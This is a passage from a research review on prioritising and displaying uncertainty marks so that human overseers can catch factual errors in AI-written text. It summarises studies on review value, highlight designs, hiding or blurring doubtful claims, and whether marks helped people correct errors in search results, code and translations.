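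The audit was a simulation in which checking a wrong fact always corrected it. The labels were also imperfect. According to AI judges, the source documents supported about 16% of the GPT-4.1 facts labeled wrong and 21% of the Qwen ones.

### Why the riskiest claim isn't always the best one to check

So far every error has counted equally and every check has cost the same. Real claims differ in how much harm an error would do, how long a check takes, and whether the overseer could fix the error if she found it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine these into one figure:

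review value = chance of error × ease of repair × severity ÷ cost of the check

The table applies the formula to three hypothetical claims. Severity is on an arbitrary scale, and ease of repair is the chance that a check leads to a correction.

| Claim | Chance of error | Severity | Ease of repair | Minutes | Review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose of a drug | 10% | 50 | 95% | 3 | 1.58 |
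| A person's middle name | 50% | 1 | 90% | 5 | 0.09 |
| The cause of a market crash | 60% | 10 | 20% | 40 | 0.03 |

This order is the reverse of the order by risk. The explanation of the crash is the most likely to be wrong, but after 40 minutes of reading, the overseer would probably still be unsure what to write instead.

The severity of an error depends on what the reader will do with the claim, so a scoring method that uses only the text can't measure it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the example of a date, which may matter little in a search index but a great deal if it sets a legal deadline. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 230 financial questions, severity depends on how the error affects the answer. Graders deduct three points out of 100 for an error that doesn't weaken what the user asked for. They deduct 25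 for one that reverses the main conclusion, and the whole answer can then score no more than 60.

A similar calculation shows whether a check is worth making. The financial-document paper compares the expected loss from accepting an output with the expected loss remaining after review plus the cost of the review. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an error would cost $1,000, and a reviewer would catch it four times out of five. The check saves 0.05 × $1,000 × 0.8 = $40 on average, so it is worth making if the reviewer's time costs $10. If an error would cost only $100, the check would save $4 on average and would not be worth the $10.

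Park and colleagues tested their formula on 720 short answers about financial tables and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had put a known type of error into each of the others. They compared a queue ordered by risk with one ordered by review value, using the same risk estimates for both and assuming every check took the same effort. They set ease of repair and severity by hand for each type of error. A wrong number, for example, got an ease of 1 and a severity of 1, because the right number was in the table. A conclusion that didn't match the evidence got 0.2 and 3. A number with a 60% chance of being wrong therefore scored 0.6 and went ahead of a conclusion with a 90% chance, which scored 0.54.

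With 144 checks for 360 wrong answers, at least 60% of the errors had to go unchecked. The risk queue left 60.5% unchecked and the review-value queue 60.0%, so almost every check found an error, and better risk scores could have found almost no more. But the two queues found different errors. About 43 of those found with the risk queue were repairable under the researchers' rules, compared with about 102 for the review-value queue. As a result, 88.1% of all errors remained after repairs with the risk queue and 71.6% with the review-value queue.

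The gain came from checking errors that were easy to repair, which left more of the serious ones unchecked. When Park and colleagues weighted each error by severity, the share left unchecked rose from 55% to 67%. In one run examined by error type, the review-value queue caught 93% of the wrong numbers but none of the answers that stretched a finding beyond its scope. An overseer might well prefer the risk queue in that case, because she can delete a seriously wrong claim or add a warning even if she can't correct it. The measure of unrepaired errors doesn't count either action as a repair.

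No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show that reviewers would find wrong numbers easy to fix or stretched claims hard to fix. The result also depends on the hand-set figures. When Park and colleagues raised the ease figures by 0.2, the review-value queue lost its advantage, leaving 88.8% of errors unrepaired compared with 88.1% for the risk queue. When they varied the figures randomly by up to 0.3, the review-value queue did better than the risk queue 84% of the time.

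Repairs can also introduce errors. In the cardiology study, an automatic system rewrote every claim the checker had rejected, though only about half of those claims were wrong. Of the 49 genuine errors the researchers traced in the final answers, 17 came from the rewriting. A human overseer may do better, but a flag alone doesn't justify changing a claim.

One check can sometimes settle several claims. If a report confuses two companies with the same name, everything it attributes to that company may be wrong. Lin and colleagues found that it is better to rank such shared points by the estimated chance that correcting them gives a complete repair than by their chance of error multiplied by the number of claims that depend on them, because a claim may have another fault as well. In their example, an entity has a 60% chance of being wrong, but whenever it is wrong, the stated relation is wrong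 too, so correcting the entity alone repairs nothing. A different entity with a 40% chance of being the only fault is a better choice. On new documents, multiplying risk by the number of dependent facts left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the errors in place than estimating the chance of a complete repair. It also did worse than checking facts one at a time.

An uncertainty score may also be informative for outputs that take little effort to check but nearly useless for those that take a lot. Yang (2026) studied this in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, using AI-written programs and mathematics answers, where a check means running tests or comparing the answer with a known solution. Among the quarter of Qwen3-8B's programs that took the most effort to check, 71% were wrong, but the uncertainty score did not reliably show which ones. A single ranking by score divided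 by effort tends to pass over such a group, even though a random check there would usually find an error.

Yang therefore tried ranking items separately within groups that take similar effort to check. When checking was limited to 10% of the effort needed to check everything, this raised the share of checks that found an error from 71% to 88% for LLaMA3-8B's programs but lowered it from 52% to 32% for Qwen3-8B's mathematics answers. Yang suggests testing both a single ranking and separate rankings on a small labelled sample. Under this approach, a checker uses separate rankings only if they do at least as well on that sample and the groups clearly differ in both error rate and how informative the scores are.

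## Choosing how to mark uncertain claims

Once the claims in a text have scores, somebody has to decide how to show them to the overseer. A display can colour a doubtful claim orange, attach a percentage, add a hedge such as "I'm not sure", or leave the claim out. Most studies of these displays asked people how much they liked a display or how much they trusted the AI when they saw it, but neither measure shows whether the display helps people judge claims better. People may like a coloured page because it looks thorough, and more trust is an improvement only if the AI deserves it.

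### Marking everything or only doubtful claims

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 104 employees of a technology company. Participants read a one-sentence answer about Beyoncé's films, about half of it wrong, beside a Wikipedia passage that they were asked to treat as correct. They first saw the answer without marks. One marked version coloured every part on a scale from red (false) to green (true), another coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5 out of 1, and a third put a number on every part. Each marked version came in two forms, one marking whole phrases and one marking single terms, such as a word or a name.

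*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the same experiment again and add a second, in which 104 other employees saw an answer to a medical or personnel question. The table gives average ratings, from 1 to 7, for trust in the AI system and how easy it was to tell whether the answer was accurate.

| Display | Trust, first experiment | Ease, first | Trust, second experiment | Ease, second |
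|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 4.29 | 2.75 | 4.81 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31 | 4.74 | 3.67 | 5.03 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 4.53 | 3.38 | 4.58 |
| Number on every phrase | 3.21 | 4.38 | 3.55 | 4.51 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62 | 4.72 | 3.34 | 4.23 |
| Only doubtful terms coloured | 3.49 | 4.88 | 3.18 | 4.44 |
| Number on every term | 3.54 | 4.32 | 2.94 | 3.57 |

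Participants also ranked the displays, and the version with all phrases coloured came first in both experiments. Its lead over the other marked versions could have been due to chance in the first experiment but was clear in the second.

The results for ease of assessment are weaker. Colouring all phrases made the answer easier to assess in the first experiment, but the smaller gain in the second could have been due to chance. Putting a number on every term made the second set of answers harder to assess than having no marks. Do and colleagues suggest that there were too many marks, because the personnel answer had 39 marked terms and the Beyoncé answer only ten. A report of several thousand words would have far more marked terms, so a display that people like on a single sentence may not suit it.

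Almost every marked version raised trust, although the answers contained many errors. Do and colleagues argue that people were adjusting their trust sensibly, because those who had first rated the answer as accurate trusted the AI less after seeing the marks, while those who had rated it as inaccurate trusted it more. But extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again, so this pattern could appear even if people learned nothing from the marks. Participants may also have given the AI credit for catching its own mistakes. The researchers made sure the marks were accurate, which real scores often aren't.

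Neither experiment tested whether people found more errors, so the choice depends partly on practical considerations. Colouring only doubtful claims makes unscored ones look safe, while colouring everything makes a long text tiring to read. Do and colleagues suggest letting readers switch off the marks on accurate terms. Another option is to colour the doubtful claims and put a faint mark on the unscored ones.

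### Colours, numbers and hedges

In *HILL*, Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024) asked nine people to try three mock-ups of a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. The participants then repeatedly chose the best and worst from small groups of related features. A feature gained a point each time it was chosen as best and lost one each time it was chosen as worst. A percentage for the whole answer scored +7 and a coloured label such as "high" scored +6, but the same kind of label without colour scored −21. Among ways of showing uncertainty inside the text, coloured marks scored +14 and hedged wording scored −17.

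Participants disliked the hedges partly because they were hard to spot, and two of the nine overlooked them. But this test measured only what people liked. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations worded to match the model's confidence helped people judge which answers were reliable. A hedge also stays in the text when somebody copies it into another document, whereas colour may not. A tool could use colour to help an overseer find the claim and a hedge to warn later readers if she leaves it unresolved.

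Numbers look more exact than colours, but people interpret them differently. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about designs that showed a confidence level for a whole answer. Some understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

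Attaching "85% confident" to a single atomic claim rules out the reading that 85% of the statements are true, because the claim makes only one statement. But a reader could still confuse the chance that the claim is true with how well a source supports it. "The model gave this answer in 17 of 20 attempts" is clearer than "85% confident" and doesn't suggest that anybody has checked the answer.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each saw a screenshot of one answer, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The answer had no mark or one of five:

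- a label for high or low confidence
- the same information in a chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt

The researchers paired both right and wrong answers with high and low confidence marks, so the marks carried no information about accuracy. They still changed people's accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Among people who saw a mark, the average rating on a five-point scale was 3.77 for answers marked high confidence and 3.62 for those marked low. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62.

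The type of mark mattered less. Trust was slightly higher with simple labels and source icons than with percentages, although most of the interviewees had said they preferred percentages to labels. These differences disappeared once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, and trust then depended mainly on its correctness.

Marks can still be useful, because they help most before the reader knows the truth, when she is deciding whether to check. The result shows that people give little weight to the type of mark once they have better information. The experiment measured trust, perceived accuracy and general impressions, but nobody had to check a claim or act on one. It also marked whole answers, so it can't show whether a mark on the wrong dose would have led people to look it up.

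### Letting readers set the cut-off

With a fixed cut-off, every reader sees the same flags. That suits an organisation that wants its staff to follow one rule, but an overseer with ten minutes may need fewer flags than one with an afternoon. Leiser and colleagues tested a mock-up with a slider that set the minimum confidence and changed the answer as people moved it. The slider scored +17, far ahead of the other ways to customise the interface. Five of the nine participants listed it among their favourite features, although some treated it as a toy.

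An overseer can easily misuse a slider by lowering the cut-off until the page looks clean, even though the errors are still there. It would help to show how many claims each setting flags and, if somebody has tested the scores on similar texts, how many errors it is likely to miss. She could then choose a setting based on how much checking she can do.

*RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early working system that leaves more of the judgement to the reader. The system samples several answers to the same prompt and draws a small bar above important words in the main answer. The blue part of the bar shows how many samples agree, the orange part shows how many contradict it, and the empty part shows how many don't mention the fact. When the reader clicks on a word, the system lists the alternatives, grouped by meaning, with links to the sentences that contain them. The reader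 can also edit the text and see how well the new version agrees with the samples.

Ten people used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo. One participant saw different birth years in the samples but kept 1936 because it appeared in more than half of them. The participant also shortened Featherstone's birthplace from a town in Massachusetts to just "Massachusetts", because the alternatives were all in that state. The claim that the flamingo had taken "much trial and error" had no support in the other samples, but the participant accepted it because it sounded plausible.

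People applied different standards to the same bars. Some would remove any claim that most samples left out, while another kept such claims as long as no sample contradicted them. The stricter approach did better in the earlier comparison of scoring methods. A system that leaves this choice to readers should probably make that clear.

The participants rated RELIC 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use but only 4.6 for how confident they felt when using it. Nine of the ten found the bars or the lists of alternatives most useful. Four rarely used a separate list of atomic claims, and one of them said the marked text took up nearly all their attention. This suggests putting the marks in the text itself, even if a tool needs a list of claims to calculate them.

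Cheng and colleagues measured how people used the system and what they thought of it, but had no comparison group and did not measure whether people's corrections were right. Three participants wanted evidence from outside the model.

### Flagging, blurring or hiding

A tool can also remove doubtful claims, or replace them with vaguer ones that are less likely to be wrong. Do and Geyer (2025) compared these options in *Hide or Highlight*, using ChatGPT biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. They assigned each of 148 employees of their company to one of five displays. Each participant read four biographies and, after each one, judged whether a statement about its subject was correct, using the biography and, if they wished, a link to Wikipedia.

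A language model made each false claim vague by rewriting it with less detail, then merged it with the true ones. For example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". The researchers then reviewed the text by hand. In the version that removed false claims, "[..]" showed where one had been removed.

| Display | Trust (1–5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
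|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

In this study, removing false facts or making them vague led to more trust than the other displays and to better judgements than highlighting them. But neither led to significantly better judgements than plain text.

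Participants who saw highlights got a third of the answers wrong, which is surprising because human annotators had labelled every fact and the highlights followed their labels. Participants could have answered by finding each statement and seeing whether it was highlighted. They may have distrusted the highlights, or relied on their impression of the text instead of checking. They also opened Wikipedia less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

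The study doesn't show that an overseer should prefer hiding claims. With perfect labels, hiding removes only errors, but filtering by real scores, as Mohri and Hashimoto did, also removes many true claims. Readers might not notice the loss. Do and Geyer's participants, who knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, didn't rate the version with deletions as significantly less complete.

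Do and Geyer say their findings don't apply to flawed AI systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. They suggest hiding doubtful text but letting readers reveal it by hovering over it. This might suit a casual reader, but an overseer checking the claims would have to uncover each one first.

Making a claim vaguer makes more sense after a check has failed to settle it. Some of RELIC's users did this, for example by changing "2007" to "2000s" when the sampled answers gave different years, all after 2000. If a tool makes such a change before anyone has checked the claim, the overseer loses the exact date she could have looked up.

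### Adding sources and reasons

An overseer can see from a score that a claim is doubtful, but she still has to find out why, and a source gives her somewhere to look. In the 2024 study, Do and colleagues also tested numbered references in the answer and highlights on the relevant parts of the source. Both raised participants' trust ratings compared with an unmarked source, but again the ratings did not test participants' judgement.

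Warren and colleagues describe source links as common in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In their survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common ways to check an answer, and asking the AI for its confidence was one of the least common. But many interviewees admitted they didn't always take the time to inspect sources. Interviewees preferred short excerpts tied to particular claims, which they could open without leaving the conversation. Such excerpts would save an overseer from searching a long page for the relevant sentence.

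HILL, the system that Leiser and colleagues built after testing their mock-ups, adds both sources and reasons. It prompts ChatGPT to fact-check its own answer, highlights the passages that ChatGPT lists as errors or subjective statements, and explains each one in a side panel. It also gives the whole answer a confidence percentage, based 50% on ChatGPT's rating of its own accuracy, 30% on the number of highlighted passages, 10% on working links, and 10% on ratings of political slant and commercial interest.

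That formula shows why a score needs an explanation. The first working link adds five percentage points, while each of the first four highlighted passages subtracts 7.5. But a link counts as working if the page loads, even if the page is unrelated to the claim. Two unrelated links would add six points and nearly offset the deduction for a detected error.

Leiser and colleagues then surveyed 17 people about HILL and ordinary ChatGPT. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated HILL much higher than ChatGPT for drawing attention to possible errors (6.71 versus 3.65). They also said they would be less critical of HILL's factual statements (3.76 versus 5.12). Leiser and colleagues warn that this could lead people to rely on HILL too much when it misses an error. The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show how often that would happen.

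Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) similarly argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that when a claim is labelled simply "supported" or "unsupported", readers who see "supported" may not ask how the source supports it. Suppose a company report gives total revenue of $847.2 million. A chatbot could copy the figure, round it to "over $847 million" or conclude that the company is doing well. A tool might mark all three as supported, but the conclusion that the company is doing well depends on what counts as doing well, and the reader may disagree.

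Sarkar and colleagues therefore propose labelling each claim with its kind of support, such as direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, generalisation from examples, or inference that needs a further assumption. An overseer could pass quickly over a quotation and spend more time on an inference. They haven't tested this proposal on readers. Their evidence that labels discourage scrutiny is also indirect and includes a survey in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking.

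Adding more labels also gives readers more to learn and creates more chances for the tool to make mistakes, and Sarkar and colleagues leave open how few categories would be enough. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for lawyers with labels that can be hard to interpret. In one example, an AI summary of a witness's testimony mentions a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited passage gives the amount but doesn't identify the policy as life insurance. The prototype rates the citation as "accurate" and "covered" but "insufficient", which a reader could easily misunderstand. The problem is much clearer from the passage itself, which the prototype displays beside the summary.

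Farzi and colleagues argue that highlighting an error isn't enough, because the reader still has to find the right information and rewrite the text. Their prototype therefore suggests what to correct and lists facts from the testimony that the summary left out, while the lawyer decides what to change. They have not tested it with users. Lawyers who accept its suggestions without reading the testimony could introduce new errors.

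## Whether marks lead people to errors

A mark on a doubtful claim is useful only if it leads to a correction. The overseer has to notice the mark, work out whether the claim is wrong and, if so, find the correct information. Several research teams have tested whether people do this by comparing their accuracy on tasks with and without marks. In Do and Geyer's test with biographies, readers did no better with highlights than with plain text. Other experiments found that marks helped, at least under some conditions.

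### Coloured numbers in search results

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each task, they used a search tool to look up the measurements of two SUVs, then chose between them. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length.

The first experiment, with 90 people, had no marks. On four easy comparisons, people chose correctly 95% of the time with a tool built on a language model and 92% of the time with an ordinary search engine. In the fifth, the model tended to give a Toyota's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, and 47% of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

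In the second experiment, all 120 participants used a language model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the tool, roughly 40 people per version. One version showed plain text, one coloured doubtful measurements red and the others green, and one used only red. The colours were based on token probabilities from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A measurement was red if the model had given its main digits a probability of 50% or less. Participants made two easy comparisons and then a hard one, on which the model's first answer was often wrong.

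| Version | Right choice on the hard task | Searches on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No colours | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 |

Both colour schemes at least doubled the share of right choices. The groups were small, so the true gain from red and green could be anywhere from about 12 to 52 percentage points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

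People with colours did better because they searched again. Among those who began the hard task by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. The colours caused few needless searches. On the preceding easy task, where the first answer was right, 5 of 24 people with colours and 2 of 19 without followed up.

The experiment's setup favoured the marks. Spatharioti and colleagues put the correct measurements into the model's instructions for every search except the first on the hard task. The wrong figure therefore usually appeared in red, and a second search usually gave the right one. If a model in ordinary use is confident in a wrong figure, the figure will be green or plain, and asking again may only repeat the mistake. Even with this setup, more than 40% of the people who saw the colours chose the wrong car.

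The later conference version, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), adds that schemes with more than two colours worked less well in pilot tests. It also reports that people who saw colours were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources. The colours showed them which numbers to doubt, but the tool let them check those numbers only by asking the same model again.

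### Marks on computer code

A similar signal did not help programmers repair code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large American technology company three short, faulty programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Each programmer had up to ten minutes per program. They saw one program without marks, one with probability marks on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with edit marks on tokens that programmers were likely to change.

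The edit marks were close to an ideal signal. Nine other programmers had already repaired the same code, six per program, and the marks covered every token that at least four of the six had edited. No ordinary tool would have this information about new code, although a company could train a model on its users' edits. The researchers set the cut-offs so that both kinds of mark covered about the same amount of code, 203 and 205 characters in total.

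| Marks | Average time | Reached the time limit | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 70% | 38% |
| Probability marks | 9.6 minutes | 70% | 30% |
| Edit marks | 8.6 minutes | 44% | 50% |

Programmers were clearly faster with edit marks than with probability marks. They were also faster with edit marks than with plain code, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance. The differences in the share of tests passed could also be due to chance. The time limit makes both results harder to interpret, because most people without edit marks ran out of time, so nobody knows how long they would have needed.

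Probability marks did so badly because they often fell on words such as "if" and "return" or on the names of new variables, where Codex could have continued in several correct ways. Choices between synonyms cause the same problem in ordinary text. One program for converting numbers to base 7 wrongly added a zero to every result. Its only edit mark was on that zero, while its probability marks were on correct code.

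Programmers might also have changed the marked tokens just because they were marked. To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues checked how often the same tokens stayed unchanged when people saw the code without marks. For the tokens with edit marks, 35% stayed unchanged with marks and 54% without. The edit marks therefore prompted extra edits, mostly in places where earlier programmers had also made changes. For the tokens with probability marks, 74% stayed unchanged with marks and 77% without, so people seem to have largely ignored these marks.

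### Marks on translations

The code experiment suggests that marks work if the signal is good enough. The results of *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional translators, are less clear-cut. The translators corrected Italian or Dutch machine translations of 64 English documents, which were social media posts and abstracts of biomedical papers.

The study involved 42 professionals, but only 24 of them edited in the main experiment. Another six had corrected the same texts beforehand to supply one set of marks, and twelve judged the quality of the results. For each language, three editors worked with each of four versions:

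- no marks
- marks on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed
- marks from a model trained on errors that people had labelled
- marks where the translation model's own probabilities varied most over ten runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time

None of the marks made editors consistently faster, not even those based on human edits. An editor's normal speed mattered much more, and the type of text also made a difference. Sarti and colleagues compared editors' work with marks to the same editors' later work on similar texts without marks. With marks, two-thirds of them were slower on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. The researchers think this is because editors have to look up a doubtful medical term but can fix an awkward phrase in a post at once.

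But the marks helped editors correct serious errors. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the translations, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Editors with marks corrected 16 to 20% more of these than editors without. The marks based on the translation model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages. The number of errors is small, but six editors worked with each version, so each figure is based on 78 chances to correct an error.

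Most editors didn't notice this benefit. They said the marks hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found the marks distracting. But an editor who corrects a marked error can't know whether she would have found it anyway, so her opinion is weak evidence of whether the marks helped. The twelve judges also saw little difference in overall quality between the versions, which is unsurprising because 13 errors spread over 413 passages hardly affect the average.

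### Finding errors or prompting edits

Editors changed marked words much more often than unmarked ones, but that alone doesn't prove the marks were in the right places, because editors may feel obliged to change a marked word. In Italian, editors who saw marks changed 12 to 16% of the text, compared with 5% for those who didn't.

Sarti and colleagues separated the two explanations by laying each set of marks over the work of editors who had never seen them. If these editors also changed the marked passages more than the rest, the marks must point to something that needs work. The measure is

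edit ratio = share of marked text edited ÷ share of unmarked text edited

A ratio of 1 means that editors were no more likely to change marked text than unmarked text. The table gives the results for the marks based on human edits. The shares for unmarked text are calculated from the published ratios.

| Editors | Marked text edited | Unmarked text edited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, saw the marks | 37% | 8% | 4.6 |
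| Italian, saw no marks | 18% | 3% | 6.0 |
| Dutch, saw the marks | 26% | 6% | 4.3 |
| Dutch, saw no marks | 28% | 11% | 2.6 |

Editors who had seen no marks still changed the marked passages far more often than the rest, so these marks identified likely problems. The two automatic kinds of mark did less well. Editors changed the passages they marked 1.8 to 3.5 times as often as the rest, whereas for random marks the ratio would have been only 1.1 to 1.2.

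The marks affected editors differently in the two languages. Italian editors who saw the marks changed about twice as much of the marked text, and more than twice as much of the unmarked text, as those who didn't, as though the marks had made them more suspicious of the whole translation. Dutch editors changed about the same amount of marked text whether or not they saw the marks, but those who saw them changed only about half as much of the rest. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part, but each version had only three editors per language, so the habits of a few individuals could also explain the difference.

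This method undervalues marks on errors that unaided editors overlook. It counts them as marks on text that needed no change, although these are the errors an overseer needs help finding. The planted errors are therefore a better test of whether marks fall on errors that people miss, and the marks did well on that test.

### Opening the source

People usually have to consult a source to check an AI-written answer, and marks can affect how often they do. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) reports a pilot study in which six people were given answers to quiz questions, each with a button that opened a source. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure". People opened the source for 70% of these and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers when the source was relevant and 16% when it was unrelated.

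The study shows that a few words of doubt can prompt a check, but not that people found more errors. The doubt applied to a whole answer, and Sohn and colleagues don't report acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers. The averages are also hard to reconcile. They imply that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, though they had seen neither.

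*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) reports more trials, though again with few people. Twelve people read AI-written answers about the internal affairs of fictional companies, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. Some answers contained a planted statement that contradicted the company's documents, one that the documents didn't support, or both. People had five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions, and they could open the documents. Each person worked through 20 answers with each display.

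| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 88% |
| Separate colours with written explanations | 87% |

All three marked displays clearly beat plain text, but the differences among them could be due to chance. Adding explanations brought no measurable gain, although participants tended to rank the display with explanations as the most useful. They opened the documents about nine times per 20 answers when they had explanations, compared with twelve for the separate colours alone. That difference is uncertain too, but several participants said the explanations saved them effort or could stand in for the evidence. If readers do rely on explanations instead of opening the documents, a wrong explanation could do more harm than a wrong colour, because they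 may never see the document that contradicts it.

### Why marks help in some tasks and not in others

The accuracy of the marks explains much of the difference between these results. In the car experiment, red usually meant a real error. The edit marks on code came from people who had repaired the same program. Kamei and colleagues used GPT-5 to detect errors they had planted. Across their whole collection of answers, it marked all 104 false or unsupported sentences and only 19 sound ones, so about 85% of its marks were right. Scores for ordinary long texts are rarely this good, and people readily ignore marks that seem to be noise, as they did with the probability marks on code.

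Wrong marks may also do harm. After their main experiment, Kamei and colleagues gave the same people 20 more answers, half of them with deliberately wrong marks. People answered 79% of the questions correctly with the wrong marks and 90% with the right ones. The two halves contained different questions, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty. Everyone had been warned that the marks could be wrong, but the warning evidently didn't make the wrong marks harmless.

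The translators' results show that a good signal doesn't guarantee faster work. Its value also depends on how long each check takes. Searching again for a car's measurements takes seconds, so even a rough signal is worth using. Checking a medical term or a legal claim may take many minutes, in which case a mark adds work unless it replaces another check.

Marks can also save time by making it easier to choose what to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested U-Lens, a tool that lists doubtful passages in order of priority and explains what might be wrong with each one. Eighteen people each checked two AI-written texts, one with U-Lens and one with a simple confidence label on every sentence, and could make five checks per text. They took 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 with the labels, and used fewer of their five checks on correct text (0.13 compared with 1.75). The experiment doesn't show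 which feature helped, because U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways, or how much either version improved on plain text, because nobody worked without marks.

Uncertainty marks may save no time if the overseer has to read everything anyway. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot where three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on patients. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work, but review took no less time because they were responsible for the contents and still had to verify everything. The drafts had no uncertainty marks. Marks might help a physician with the same duty find more errors, but she still couldn't skip the unmarked parts.

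A reader also needs enough skill to act on a mark. In the code experiment, programmers with less than a year of experience in the language passed 8% of the tests, averaged over all three versions, compared with 52% for those with more than five years. The less experienced programmers also found it harder to work out what to do about a mark. One programmer reported not knowing whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

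The U-Lens results show the same gap between finding an error and recognising it. When people used the tool, nearly every claim they checked was a real error, but they reached the right verdict in only 73% of their checks. With the sentence labels they were right in 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were mostly unfamiliar with the topics, although they could consult Wikipedia. When an overseer can't settle a doubtful claim, access to an expert may help her more than better marks would.

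### What happens to the unmarked text

People may assume that unmarked text has been checked. Several programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues said they took unmarked code to be correct. One U-Lens user told Mei and colleagues that he would never have verified an error in a sentence the tool hadn't marked. Another, when he had time, spent extra effort looking for problems outside the marks.

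The evidence on how people behaved is less clear than their own accounts. The Dutch editors who saw marks changed less of the unmarked text, but the Italian ones changed more. In the code experiment, programmers left unchanged about 87% of the tokens that never had edit marks, whether or not the other tokens were marked. This is a rough estimate, worked back from averages for 30 people, but it gives no sign of neglect. The main experiment by Kamei and colleagues couldn't have detected neglect of unmarked errors, because every planted error had a mark.

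A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the chance that a reader finds an error in plain text, m the chance that she finds a marked error, and u the chance that she finds an unmarked error in a text with marks. If the marks cover a share r of the errors, she finds rm + (1 − r)u of them. The marks help when

r > (s − u) ÷ (m − u)

Suppose a checker would find 30% of the errors in plain text. With marks, she finds 80% of the marked errors but only 10% of the others. The marks then help if they cover more than about 29% of the errors. If they cover 60%, she finds 52% of all errors, but if they cover only 20%, she finds 24%, fewer than she would without marks. If marks don't reduce her attention to the rest of the text, she still finds 30% of the unmarked errors, so any coverage helps as long as she has time to check the false alarms.

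Readers are most likely to neglect confident errors in this way, because those errors get no mark. Zhang and colleagues, who built SpanUQ, therefore recommend telling readers plainly in the display that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness. They also advise against any design that makes unmarked text look verified, which would rule out a green tick beside every claim with a low uncertainty score.

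Marks can't be placed on missing content. In the base 7 program, removing the extra zero was enough to pass every test, but the program still lacked code for a special case. Three of the nine programmers with edit marks submitted it in that state, as did three of ten with probability marks and two of eleven without marks. The marks therefore don't seem to have made this mistake more common. The three who made it with edit marks finished sooner, in 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5 for those without marks, perhaps because the marks made them think the program was finished.

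One remedy is to mark the source document instead of the output, as *CARE* does for medical summaries. In a small randomised study, Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians review summaries with and without its flags. The clinicians themselves highlighted 50% of the omitted content without the flags and 60% with them, a gain that could be due to chance. All three were co-authors of the paper. Nobody scored the summaries they produced, so it is unknown whether the flags improved them.

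## Whether finer marks work better than coarser ones

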